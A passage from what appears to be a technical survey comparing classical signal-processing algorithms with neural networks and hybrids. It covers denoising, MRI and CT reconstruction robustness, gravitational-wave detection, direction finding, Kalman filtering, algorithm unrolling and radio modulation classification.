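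Mohan and colleagues then deleted every additive constant and retrained. Write $R$ for the ReLU step and $W_1, \dots, W_L$ for the layers' weights. For any $\alpha \ge 0$, multiplying a number by $\alpha$ does not change its sign, so

$$R(\alpha z) = \alpha R(z),$$
$$f(\alpha y) = W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 \alpha y)) = \alpha\, W_L R(\cdots R(W_1 y)) = \alpha f(y).$$

Without the constants, the network's output scales with its input, so for an image with noise of standard deviation 90, $f(y) = 9 f(y/9)$. The image $y/9$ has noise of standard deviation 10, which is inside the training range, but only one-ninth of the original contrast. Photographs contain plenty of faint detail, which probably explains why the network still denoises the fainter image so well. All four architectures denoised well far outside their training range when the constants were removed.

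Classical wavelet shrinkage has the same weakness if its threshold is fixed. With noise of standard deviation 10, a threshold of 30 removes 99.7% of the coefficients that contain only noise. At a standard deviation of 90, 74% of them exceed the threshold, and each is reduced by only 30. The usual remedy is to estimate the noise level from the data and set the threshold in proportion to it, which makes the method scale with its input. A network without constants has to do something similar, because it can only compare its responses with each other.

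This invariance is a disadvantage when the true scale of the signal is known. The two-unit network for the antenna problem used constants to encode that the position lies between −1 and 1. The best function without constants is the linear estimator, which is less accurate.

Removing the constants also makes the network easier to inspect. With $b_y = 0$, each output pixel is a sum of the noisy pixels weighted by a row of $A_y$. A Wiener filter uses the same weights at every pixel, whereas the trained networks' weights changed from pixel to pixel, averaging over flat regions but not across edges. The weights also spread over a wider area as the noise increased, as a Wiener filter's do.

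Mohan and colleagues found that most singular values of $A_y$ were close to zero, so the network discards most directions in the input and keeps a few that match features of the image. The number of directions it keeps is roughly inversely proportional to the noise level. Wavelet shrinkage also keeps a few directions, but it chooses them from a fixed set.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) also removes the constants throughout a newer U-Net design and puts a fixed bank of Gabor filters in front. According to *Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026), the results of ordinary networks can still degrade substantially when the noise is much stronger or weaker than in training.

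Scaling handles changes in the strength of the noise but not in its type, because Gaussian noise multiplied by any number is still Gaussian. *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) reports that networks trained on Gaussian noise fail on real-world noise, and proposes transforming the noise before denoising. Gravitational-wave searches whiten their data for a similar reason. Even so, Sage found fewer signals at a false-alarm rate of one per month when its training noise lacked spectra from the test month.

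### Unfamiliar images and sampling patterns

In accelerated MRI, the standard classical approach looks for an image $x$ that fits the incomplete Fourier measurements $y$ and is also sparse, meaning that few of its wavelet coefficients are large:

$$\min_x\ \|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda \|Hx\|_1.$$

Here $A$ is the measurement matrix, $H$ is the wavelet transform and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Total variation, a related method, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead. If the scanner measures different coefficients, the engineer changes $A$.

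In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks for MRI and for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements. They added small letters and playing-card symbols to the images to see whether the networks would reproduce them. A CT network trained only on images of ellipses erased them all, but Deep MRI, an MRI network, reproduced them clearly even though its training data contained none.

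Antun and colleagues also gave some networks more measurements than they had trained on. A sparse method should improve with more measurements, but the ellipse network and an MRI network called DAGAN got worse. A likely explanation is that each sampling pattern produces its own artefacts, and a network trained on one pattern learns to remove only that pattern's artefacts.

*Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (Nagler, Zach and Pock, 2026) reports a more recent test on recorded knee scans. It compares total variation, a variational network and the paper's own method. The variational network is a learned method with about 30 million weights. The paper's own method learns a small model of what images look like and combines it with the formula for the measurements. The table shows the PSNR of each method's images in decibels. "Zero filling" sets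 the missing coefficients to zero and inverts the Fourier transform.

| Sampling pattern | Zero filling | Total variation | Variational network | Small image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, a quarter of the data, as in the network's training | 27.2 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| Same, with half as many central calibration lines | 24.1 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Same as training, but with the lines rotated | 31.1 | 33.7 | 24.7 | 37.1 |
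| Radial, an eleventh of the data | 28.8 | 33.2 | 20.6 | 35.1 |
| Random points, an eighth of the data | 32.2 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 35.8 |

The variational network outperformed total variation by nearly 4 dB in its training setting. Rotating the lines made the problem easier, as the zero-filling column shows, but the network's performance dropped by 12 dB. On the last three patterns it did worse than zero filling. On radial data it also added structures that were not in the reference image.

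The comparison favours the other two methods somewhat, because Nagler and colleagues tuned those methods' settings for each sampling pattern but used the network's published weights unchanged. A network trained on many patterns might have coped better. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) supports this with the finding that varying the sampling during training made reconstruction more robust to new kinds of scan than adding noise to the images did.

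The variational network already contains the measurement formula, which it uses in steps that bring the image closer to the measured data. The formula did not keep the network accurate when the data changed, because its other parts had trained on a single pattern. One weak point may be that the network estimates the sensitivities of the receiver coils itself. A scanner has several coils, each most sensitive to nearby tissue. *UEPS* (2026) finds that learned sensitivity estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data, and that their errors can spread through the rest of the reconstruction. It instead reconstructs each coil's image separately. This ignores the relationships between coils, but it performed about as well on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

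The small image model trained only on finished images, so a new sampling pattern changed nothing it had learned. It has 7,348 weights.

Networks look better when the images change but the sampling stays the same. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared two trained networks against sparse reconstruction and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They trained or tuned every method on one collection of knee scans and tested it on another, then did the same between knees and brains. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, and the best one on familiar data was usually still the best on unfamiliar data.

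Sparse reconstruction can lose accuracy under a shift because $\lambda$ was tuned on the original data, but the tuning may not explain much of the loss. The second set of knee scans had thinner slices and a lower SNR, so it was probably harder for any method. Darestani and colleagues also used a network outside the comparison to select the 100 hardest of 995 images from the original distribution, and again all the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy.

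They had to adjust the resolution of the new scans before testing the variational network, because its results depend strongly on the resolution of the Fourier data. Without this correction, the network was particularly sensitive to the shift, which agrees with its failures on new sampling patterns in Nagler and colleagues' test.

Nagler and colleagues' results were also less reassuring for changes in the images. On one type of brain scan, with the familiar sampling pattern, the variational network scored 0.84 on structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, while total variation scored 0.91. The two studies used different training sets and tuned their classical methods differently, so the evidence on whether networks keep their lead is mixed.

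Sparse methods also rely on assumptions fitted to data, but they have only a few parameters to refit. Darestani and colleagues point out that a few images from the new setting may be enough to refit them. A network may instead need a large new training set. The LE-MMSE formula is also limited by its training data, since it can only average values from its training images.

### Small changes to the measurements

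Antun and colleagues' best-known result concerns tiny changes. For each network $f$, they searched for a small change $r$ to the image that made

$$\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$$

as large as possible. Changes that were almost invisible produced severe artefacts in several networks, some of which a doctor could mistake for real anatomy. Adding random noise a quarter of the size of the change did not remove the artefact in Deep MRI. The same changes had little effect on a sparse method.

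This comparison was unequal because the search had targeted the networks. Darestani and colleagues repeated it on ten knee images, searching for a separate change for each method. Sparse reconstruction was vulnerable to the changes designed for it, which had only a mild effect on a U-Net. The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change for any method, so the experiment doesn't show which is most robust. Darestani and colleagues also describe an experiment from *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) in which total variation, rewritten as a network and attacked in the same way, was less robust than a U-Net.

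A small example shows why both kinds of method struggle. Suppose a scanner records one number from two pixels, $y = x_1 + 0.01\,x_2$, and the only possible images are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their measurements are 1.00 and 1.01. A method that reproduces both images must turn a change of 0.01 in the measurement into a change of 1 in the second pixel, so it magnifies measurement errors a hundredfold. Sparse reconstruction that fits the measurement exactly returns $(1.01, 0)$ for the second image. This method is stable but always misses the second pixel.

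Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove in general that a method becomes unstable if it accurately recovers two images whose difference is almost invisible to the scanner. Ordinary training can cause this instability because it rewards accurate recovery of every training image. They show that a network can beat sparse reconstruction by recovering such images accurately, and that the larger the improvement, the greater the instability. Sparse methods have stability guarantees only when the measurements keep sparse images well apart, and the two-pixel scanner's measurements do not.

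Noise in the training measurements reduces this magnification. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the images are equally likely, the MMSE estimate of the second pixel is 0.38 for a reading of 1.00 and 0.62 for a reading of 1.01, so the magnification falls from 100 to about 25. The estimate is also less certain, because the reading barely distinguishes the two images.

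Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend the theory to nonlinear measurements and to methods that return several possible images. If a method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the data, it cannot add a false detail larger than the greatest distance between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurement. In the example, with errors of up to 0.01, that distance is 1, the whole second pixel. They also prove that methods that are too stable will add small false details, so choosing a classical method does not avoid the problem.

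Networks in common use are still sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for changes to the data that would make a U-Net or a variational network draw a short white line that was not in the scan. After zero filling, the original and altered data gave nearly identical images, differing on average by at most about 0.3% of the pixel range. The networks' outputs differed by about 0.8% to 5%. Standard image-quality scores could not reliably detect the false lines. They did not test a classical method in this way, and they say that researchers have not yet agreed on whether classical methods are more stable.

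These are worst cases, and scanners have no attacker, but ordinary noise can also cause errors. Gottschling and colleagues added each of 100 random noise patterns to an image, and the one that affected Deep MRI most produced a false dark area.

### Inputs built to trigger a detector

Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, trained a network to scan recordings from the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors and mark the times of possible black-hole mergers. It found about 89% of simulated signals added to recorded noise, with a false alarm about every 20 minutes. It also found every merger in the first catalogue of real events except the one merger of two neutron stars. The network had trained only on black holes, and a template bank with only black-hole templates might well have missed that event too.

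Gebhard and colleagues then kept the network fixed and changed its input. They started from three seconds of noise and adjusted the data until the network's output indicated a signal at a chosen time. Some of the added patterns looked like mergers, with oscillations that grew faster and stronger, but others looked nothing like them, which suggests that the network had not learned to respond only to mergers. They could still produce detections when they forced every value to be non-negative, which is physically impossible, and when they set the data to zero for a quarter of a second around the chosen time.

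In white noise, the smallest input that makes a matched filter falsely detect a signal is a weak copy of that signal. For the waveform $(1, 2, 2)$ and a threshold of 6.98, this input is 0.78 times the waveform.

Larger inputs can still exceed the threshold without resembling the signal. A single spike, $(0, 0, 10)$, has a correlation of 20, far above it. Glitches cause false alarms this way, and Gebhard and colleagues describe a common type that resembles the merger of two heavy black holes. But the engineer has the waveform and can check the fit. The best-fitting copy of the waveform leaves a squared error of 55.6, where noise alone would leave about 2. The $\chi^2$ test in gravitational-wave searches works on this principle. A network has no explicit waveform, so any such test has to be done outside the network.

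The importance of the constructed inputs depends on how often similar ones occur by chance. Gebhard and colleagues did not measure this or try the same search on a template bank. Time slides partly measure it, because any accidental triggers in recorded noise count towards the false alarm rate. But detector noise changes from hour to hour, so a rate measured on one stretch of data may not hold for the next, which is also a problem for matched-filter searches.

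## Ways of building a classical algorithm into a network

The variational network failed on unfamiliar MRI sampling patterns even though it contained a correct classical formula. A hybrid's behavior therefore depends on which steps the designer fixes and what training can change.

The simplest hybrids run a classical operation before the network, as Aframe does when it heterodynes gravitational-wave data. Designs that mix the two more closely may keep whole steps of a classical algorithm and train the rest, keep only the form of each step, or keep only the order in which results pass between steps.

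### Fixed steps in CT reconstruction

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much each ray weakens. If $x$ is the image and the matrix $A$ adds up the pixels along each ray, the readings are $y = Ax$. A classical way to recover the image is

$$\hat x = A^{T}(AA^{T})^{-1}y.$$

Multiplying by $A^T$ is called back-projection because it adds each ray's value to every pixel on that ray. Suppose one ray passes through two pixels and gives a reading of 4, the sum of their values. Then $AA^T = 2$, so multiplying the reading by $(AA^T)^{-1}$ gives 2, and back-projection assigns 2 to both pixels. True values of 3 and 1 would give the same reading, and only a ray from another angle could distinguish the two cases.

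For a complete scan, $(AA^T)^{-1}$ is a convolution $K$ along the row of detectors. Many scanners emit a fan of rays instead of parallel ones, so each reading also needs a weight. With these weights in a diagonal matrix $W$, the method, called filtered back-projection, becomes

$$\hat x = \max\{0,\ A^{T}KW\,y\}.$$

All of these steps are ordinary network operations: a multiplication, a convolution, a linear layer and a ReLU. In 2016 Würfl and colleagues used this to turn the method into a network that keeps back-projection fixed and trains only $W$ and $K$. Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds*, call this approach known-operator learning. A fixed step can be almost any operation, as long as software can compute how its output changes with its input, because training uses this information to adjust the layers before it.

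With a complete scan, the formula supplies every weight, so no training is needed. When some angles are missing, the formula leaves parts of the image too faint, and training improved the result by compensating for the missing rays. When plotted, the trained weights resembled a set that Schäfer and colleagues had found by intuition for the same problem. A network with this structure can learn little except weights for the readings, so the resemblance is more informative than a similar pattern deep inside a generic network would be. However, the weights suit only one arrangement of scanner and angles, so a new arrangement requires new training.

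For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, with 180 angles and 512 detectors, $W$ has 92,160 weights, while a single dense layer from readings to pixels would have 24 billion, which take up 90 GiB. The back-projection matrix is as large as the dense layer's, but most of its entries are zero, and software computes its effect by tracing rays without storing the matrix.

Maier and colleagues also applied the approach to a classical filter for finding blood vessels, which computes second derivatives of the image at several scales and scores how tube-like the result is. Their version, Frangi-Net, trains the derivative filters and keeps the scoring formula. It beat the original filter on every measure they used. It had less than 6% as many trainable parameters as a U-Net and a slightly smaller area under the detection curve, 0.960 against 0.974. Adding a trainable filter in front raised the area to 0.972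 and the parameter count to 8.5% of the U-Net's. The remaining difference in area was not statistically significant.

### The error bound for known steps

Maier and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. Suppose that the true function is a chain of steps and that a network approximates each step with one layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest error that layer $l$ makes, and let $\Lambda_l$ be the largest factor by which the true steps after it can magnify a difference in their input. Then for every input

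$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \le \sum_l \Lambda_l\,\varepsilon_l.$$

A layer that computes its step exactly has $\varepsilon_l = 0$, so its term disappears and the bound shrinks.

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the steps are continuous and magnify differences by no more than a limited factor, and that the true function is this chain. It also takes the errors of the learned layers as given, without showing that training makes them small.

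A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, because errors in different layers can cancel. Suppose the true function doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and then triples it, giving $6x$. Two learned layers that triple and then double also compute $6x$, so their error is 0. In the bound, the first layer's error of up to 1 is magnified threefold to 3, and the second layer adds up to 3 more, for a total of 6. Replacing the second layer with the correct tripling step halves the bound to 3. But the network now computes $9x$, so its actual error rises to as much as 3 until someone retrains the first layer.

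The bound also concerns the worst input, whereas engineers usually want to know the average error on new data. Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, acknowledge this gap and bound the expected squared error instead:

$$E\,\|f(X)-\hat f(X)\|^2 \le \sum_{l\ \text{learned}} \alpha_l\,(r_l+d_l), \qquad d_l = k_l\,p_l\cdot\frac{\log N}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $p_l$ is the number of trainable parameters in layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ again measures how much later steps magnify the layer's error. The term $r_l$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, and it falls as the layer gains units. The term $d_l$, in which $k_l$ is a constant, is the error due to limited data. The formula holds only if each learned layer satisfies a bound of this form on its own.

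Known steps again drop out of the sum. That alone does not explain why the CT network should beat a dense one, because each network in the comparison has exactly one learned layer and therefore one term. (This version of the CT network trains only $W$ and fixes the filter as well.) The difference lies in the size of the terms. For an image of $H \times H$ pixels, the dense layer has $H^2$ times as many parameters. If the constants and the remaining errors are equal, it needs more training data by a factor of roughly

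$$\frac{H^2}{4\,\|K\|^2\,\|A^T\|^2},$$

where the norms are the largest magnifications by the filter and by back-projection. The saving in data is therefore not simply the saving in parameters.

Maier and colleagues found that the bound followed the measured test error in experiments at several image sizes. They had fitted the bound's constants to each set of runs, so the agreement supports the shape of the curve more than its height.

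Both theorems require the fixed step to be correct. If it is wrong, its error is added back to the sum, and training can reduce the damage only if another layer can compensate. Suppose the detector is one position to the side of where the software assumes. A trained filter $K$ can undo the shift because shifting a signal is a convolution, but trained weights $W$ cannot because they only rescale readings. Keeping more of the algorithm fixed saves parameters but leaves fewer ways to compensate for mistakes in the fixed steps.

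### A learned covariance in direction finding

Direction finding estimates the angles from which waves reach a row of antennas. If neighbouring antennas are half a wavelength apart, the phase of a wave from a distant source at angle $\theta$ lags by $\pi\sin\theta$ from each antenna to the next. At 30 degrees the lag is a quarter of a cycle, so four antennas record the signal multiplied by $(1, -i, -1, i)$. Each entry is $-i$ times the previous one, and that factor determines the angle.

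ESPRIT, a classical method from the 1980s, extends this to $M$ sources at once:

1. It averages the products of the antenna readings over many moments, called snapshots, to estimate their covariance matrix.
2. It computes the eigenvectors of that matrix and keeps the $M$ with the largest eigenvalues.
3. It finds the $M \times M$ matrix $F$ that turns the rows of these eigenvectors for antennas 1 to $N-1$ into the rows for antennas 2 to $N$.
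4. It computes each angle from an eigenvalue of $F$, as $\theta_m = \arcsin(-\angle\lambda_m/\pi)$, where $\angle$ is the phase.

The method fails when two sources send the same signal, for instance when one is a reflection of the other. Equal signals from 0 and 30 degrees always add up to the pattern $(2,\ 1-i,\ 0,\ 1+i)$. The covariance matrix then has one large eigenvalue instead of two, and the entries of its eigenvector are not related by a constant factor. Too few snapshots or misplaced antennas also degrade the result.

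SubspaceNet changes only the covariance matrix. As Gast, Le Magoarou and Shlezinger (2025), in *Near Field Localization via AI-Aided Subspace Methods*, describe it, a convolutional network takes in correlations between the antennas at several time delays and outputs an $N \times N$ matrix $Q$. The method then uses

$$\hat R = QQ^H + \epsilon I$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$, which is a valid covariance matrix whatever the network outputs. The eigenvector and angle calculations stay as they were. Training reduces the error in the final angles by differentiating through those calculations, so nobody has to supply a correct covariance matrix as a target. In the reflection example, any matrix whose two leading eigenvectors span the patterns for 0 and 30 degrees would do.

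Keeping the classical steps also makes it possible to estimate how uncertain each angle is. In *AI-Aided ESPRIT for Joint DoA Estimation and Uncertainty Extraction*, Zohar and Shlezinger (2026) derive how a small error in the covariance matrix affects the eigenvectors and then the angles. In the last step, a phase error $\delta$ becomes an angle error of size $\delta/(\pi\cos\theta)$, so the same phase error causes twice as much angle error at 60 degrees as at 0. They insert the network's matrix into the resulting error formula, which also gives the correlation between the errors of different sources. Training first minimises the angle error and then adds a penalty when the predicted variance differs from the squared error.

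Zohar and Shlezinger ran simulations, mostly with eight antennas, 100 snapshots and two sources. Their method stayed accurate with identical signals and with miscalibrated antennas, where ordinary ESPRIT failed. Its predicted uncertainty rose along with its errors when one source moved close to the other or towards the ends of the angular range.

The theory behind the uncertainty estimates only partly applies when a network produces the covariance matrix. It covers small random errors around the true matrix, and the formula assumes that they shrink as snapshots accumulate, but a network's matrix can have systematic errors that more snapshots don't remove. The training penalty can correct for these errors on data like the training data, and Zohar and Shlezinger trained and tested each method on the same kind of data. One of their two uncertainty scores is also the quantity that their training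 minimises.

### When the fixed angle formula is wrong

ESPRIT's angle formula assumes that the source is far enough away for its wavefronts to be straight. Close to the antennas the wavefronts curve, and the phase lag between neighboring antennas varies along the row. For a row of length $D$ and a wavelength $\lambda$, the usual minimum distance for the formula is $2D^2/\lambda$. At a wavelength of 1 cm, this is about 25 cm for eight antennas half a wavelength apart, but about 325 m for 256 of them. With a large array, the formula would be wrong for many nearby users, and it doesn't include their distance.

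Gast and colleagues therefore still had the network learn the covariance but had to change the fixed step, which required a new derivation and a new training objective. One of their methods replaces ESPRIT with MUSIC, another classical algorithm, which searches over both angle and distance for patterns orthogonal to the eigenvectors that contain only noise. Finding the peaks of that search is not differentiable, so they trained the network to make the patterns at the true positions orthogonal to those eigenvectors. In simulations, the new methods outperformed classical and earlier learned ones.

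Another option is to learn only the physical values that the classical algorithm has wrong. Chatelier, Mateos-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based learning for DoA estimation and array calibration via continuous sparse recovery*, train only the position and gain of each antenna, which comes to 24 real numbers for eight antennas. They criticize SubspaceNet for needing a large convolutional network and training data with known directions. Their method finds one source at a time. It picks the direction whose expected pattern correlates best with the readings, removes that source's contribution and repeats. It can handle sources with identical signals because it doesn't need a separate eigenvector for each source.

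The calibration needs no known directions. The software estimates the directions using the nominal antenna positions, then holds them fixed and adjusts the positions and gains so that the expected patterns fit the readings better. In simulations, this compensated for severe errors and beat conventional methods. But some errors cannot be detected from this kind of data. For example, if all the antennas are 2% closer together than assumed, the assumed spacing fits the readings equally well when every $\sin\theta$ is 2% smaller. Resolving this ambiguity requires two antennas with known positions and gains, or sources in known directions.

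### A learned gain in the Kalman filter

KalmanNet, a design from 2021, also replaces one quantity in a classical algorithm. The Kalman filter tracks something that changes, such as the position of a vehicle. At every time step it predicts the position from a model of the motion and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement $z$:

$$\hat s = \hat s_{\text{pred}} + G\,(z-\hat s_{\text{pred}}), \qquad G = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

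In this one-dimensional version, $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error, $R$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $G$ is the gain. If the prediction is 10 with variance 3 and the measurement is 14 with variance 1, the gain is 0.75 and the estimate is 13. If the measurement's variance were really 9, the right gain would be 0.25 and the estimate 11. With linear motion and Gaussian noise of known variance, the filter is the MMSE estimator, but engineers often have to guess the variances.

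KalmanNet keeps the Kalman filter's prediction and correction but computes the gain $G$ with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It therefore doesn't need the variances, and an engineer can still inspect the prediction, the gain and the correction at every step.

The drawback is that KalmanNet does not automatically produce an error estimate. The classical filter computes the variance of its error as it runs. In the one-dimensional case this variance equals $GR$, or 0.75 in the first example. This relation holds only for the optimal gain, and using it requires $R$, one of the quantities KalmanNet is designed to work without.

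A wrong motion model also limits what a learned gain can achieve. If an object moves two units per step but the motion model is for a stationary object, a constant gain of 0.5 leaves the estimate two units behind. A gain of 0.8 cuts the lag to half a unit but doubles the variance that measurement noise adds to the estimate, from a third of $R$ to two thirds. A network can vary the gain with the data, but the gain is still its only way to correct for the missing motion.

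### Iterations as layers

Many classical methods repeat the same update until the answer stops changing. Unrolling turns a fixed number of these updates into the layers of a network and trains their parameters. *Learned iterative networks* (Hauptmann and Öktem, 2026) describes the iterative scheme as a blueprint for the set of functions that training searches. It counts variational networks, such as the one in the MRI tests, among these networks.

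The original example is sparse recovery. The task is to find a vector $s$ with few nonzero entries from measurements $y = As$ plus noise, usually by minimising $\tfrac12\|y-As\|^2+\rho\|s\|_1$. Iterative soft-thresholding repeats the step

$$s^{(k+1)} = T_{\mu\rho}\!\left(s^{(k)}+\mu A^T(y-As^{(k)})\right), \qquad T_\beta(v)=\max\{0,v-\beta\}-\max\{0,-v-\beta\}.$$

The part in brackets moves the estimate towards a better fit, with step size $\mu$. $T_\beta$ then sets entries within $\beta$ of zero to zero and moves the others towards zero by $\beta$. Computing $T_\beta$ takes two ReLU units per entry. The MMSE estimator for the antenna problem is exactly half of $T_1$.

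In 2010 Gregor and LeCun turned a fixed number of these steps into layers of the form

$$s^{(k+1)} = T_{\beta_k}\!\left(W^{(1)}_k y+W^{(2)}_k s^{(k)}\right).$$

When $W^{(1)}_k=\mu A^T$, $W^{(2)}_k=I-\mu A^TA$ and $\beta_k=\mu\rho$, each layer computes one step of the classical algorithm. Training can therefore start from the exact algorithm, as it did for the networks initialized as template banks. According to Monga and colleagues, the trained network reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of the classical algorithm.

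A small example shows where such a gain can come from. Let $A = (1, 0.5)$, with one measurement of 2, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.8$. Starting from zero, the first classical step gives $(1.52, 0.72)$. The second entry then falls by 0.032 per step and reaches zero at step 24, as the iterates approach the solution $(1.9, 0)$. The classical algorithm cannot finish in one step with any step size, but a single layer with $W^{(1)} = (1, 0)^T$ and a threshold of 0.1 returns $(1.9, 0)$, and it gives the exact solution for every other measurement.

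The trained layer is fast because $A$ is built into its weights. If the scanner or antenna changes so that $A = (0.5, 1)$, the solution for a measurement of 2 becomes $(0, 1.9)$. The classical algorithm finds this solution once an engineer enters the new matrix, but the trained layer still returns $(1.9, 0)$. Variational networks for MRI avoid this particular failure because they take the measurement matrix as an input.

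The number of trainable parameters depends on how closely the layers follow the algorithm. The table gives this number for 10 measurements, 20 unknowns and 10 layers.

| What training sets | Per layer | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Step size and threshold | 2 | 20 |
| Both matrices and the threshold, shared by all layers | 601 | 601 |
| $W^{(1)}$ and the threshold, with $W^{(2)} = I - W^{(1)}A$ | 201 | 2,010 |
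| Both matrices and the threshold, separate in each layer | 601 | 6,010 |

An ordinary ReLU network with ten layers of 20 units would have 4,000 weights. Unrolling therefore saves parameters only when the designer also shares them or ties them to $A$.

There is a theoretical reason to tie $W^{(2)}_k$ to $W^{(1)}_k$. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof by Chen and colleagues that, for measurements without noise, $W^{(2)}_k$ must approach $I-W^{(1)}_kA$ and the thresholds must approach zero if the network's outputs converge to the true sparse vector as depth increases. With this tie, and for sufficiently sparse vectors, some choice of weights makes the error fall exponentially with the number of layers. Later work showed that the matrices need no training, because an optimisation based on $A$ alone finds good ones. That leaves roughly the parameters in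 the first row of the table to be learned.

These results prove that good weights exist but don't show that training finds them. One proof in the review, by Karan and colleagues, does cover training, for a version of approximate message passing, a relative of soft-thresholding, that keeps the classical matrices fixed and replaces the thresholding function with a small network. If the entries of the unknown vector are statistically independent, then under suitable conditions training brings the error arbitrarily close to that of the same algorithm with the exact MMSE estimator for each entry.

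### How much of each step to leave to training

Shlezinger and colleagues sort unrolled designs by what training may change. The most restricted designs learn only settings such as step sizes. One such method for steering radio beams could often run with a different number of antennas without retraining, because nothing in it depends on that number. Designs like Gregor and LeCun's learn the numbers that describe the problem itself. Others keep the classical update and add a learned correction. For example, one method for dividing power between transmitters computes the usual weight for each transmitter, then uses two networks to scale and shift it. The most flexible designs replace the updates with networks and keep only the flow of information between them.

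DeepSIC belongs to this last group. It separates the signals of several phones transmitting at the same time, and it starts from a classical algorithm called soft interference cancellation. Suppose two phones send signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a receiver picks up $2s_1+s_2$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.04. If the reading is 1.1, the algorithm first estimates each signal by treating the other as extra noise, which gives a probability of 98.6% that phone 1 sent $+1$ and 63% that phone 2 did. On the next pass, it subtracts phone 1's expected contribution, 1.94, from the reading. This leaves $-0.84$, and the probability that phone 2 sent $+1$ drops to 0.2%.

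DeepSIC replaces each of these probability calculations with a small network. Two phones and five passes would need ten networks, each of which receives the reading and the current probabilities for the other phone. No one has to supply the strengths 2 and 1 or the noise variance, and the receiver's response does not have to be linear. The intermediate values are still probabilities, so engineers can train the networks one pass at a time against the symbols the phones actually sent. When the channel changes, however, engineers have to retrain the networks, though often only some of them, whereas the classical algorithm needs only new values for the strengths.

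Shlezinger and colleagues also compared the four kinds of design on a simulated problem, splitting a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix into a part with very simple structure and a part that is sparse after a known transform. The classical algorithm needed more than 100,000 iterations to converge. They unrolled ten of its iterations in four ways, with between 30 and 10,000,000 trainable parameters.

When the algorithms had an exact description of the problem, all four networks reached about the same error after ten layers, so 30 parameters, three per layer, were enough. All four had much lower error than the classical algorithm at its tenth iteration. That comparison favors the networks, because Shlezinger and colleagues had tuned the classical settings for the final result and not for the first ten iterations. The 30-parameter network is in effect the same algorithm tuned for ten iterations.

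The training method also mattered. In the 30-parameter version, training all the layers together from the start did badly because it adjusted every layer using only the final error. Training one layer at a time against the correct answer worked better, and following this with joint training worked best. Layer-by-layer training is possible because each layer outputs an estimate of the answer, unlike the hidden layers of a generic network.

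The designs' performance diverged when Shlezinger and colleagues gave the algorithms a noisy description of the problem. All four still beat the classical algorithm, and the network that could learn a new transform in every layer did clearly best. The network that replaced the transform with convolutional layers started from the wrong description and had trouble moving away from it, despite having the most parameters.

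## Comparisons of engineered, learned and combined systems

Shlezinger and colleagues' four unrolled networks all came from one classical algorithm. Engineers can often choose more widely, among engineered, learned and hybrid systems. Researchers have compared these options directly in radio and speech, and found that the best one depends on the noise level and the amount of training data.

### Identifying a radio signal's modulation

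A modulation scheme is the rule by which a transmitter turns bits into a radio wave. A receiver that monitors the airwaves often has to identify the scheme from the signal alone. The usual hand-made features for this are cumulants, which are combinations of averaged powers of the samples. For complex samples $x$ with mean 0 and average power 1, one of them is

$$C_{40} = E[x^4] - 3\,(E[x^2])^2.$$

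Its value is −2 for a scheme with two opposite phases, −1 for QPSK when its four points are the corners of a square, −0.68 for 16 points on a square grid, and 0 for Gaussian noise.

*Deep Meets Classical* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-made features with a small convolutional network on simulated recordings of 128 samples, covering 11 modulation schemes at 20 SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. The classical method fitted standard classifiers to 16 hand-made statistics, so only its features were engineered. The network had about 198,000 weights and worked on the raw samples.

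The combined system, FuseAMC, trains the network and a cumulant classifier separately. The classifier uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each part outputs 11 probabilities, and a logistic regression combines all 22 into the final answer. FuseAMC identified 55.8% of 44,000 test signals, 5.1 percentage points more than the best cumulant classifier (a support vector machine) and 3.2 points more than the network alone.

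| System | Accuracy at 0 dB and below | Accuracy at 6 dB and above |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulants with a support vector machine | 24.1% | 84.3% |
| Cumulants with boosted trees | 23.6% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional network | 33.6% | 76.2% |
| FuseAMC | 33.7% | 83.5% |

FuseAMC roughly matches the better of its two components at each end of the noise range, and it beats both by up to about 2 points between 0 and 2 dB. Its overall lead therefore depends on the mix of strong and weak signals. Eleven of the 20 noise levels are at or below 0 dB, and a receiver that handled only strong signals would do slightly better with the support vector machine alone.

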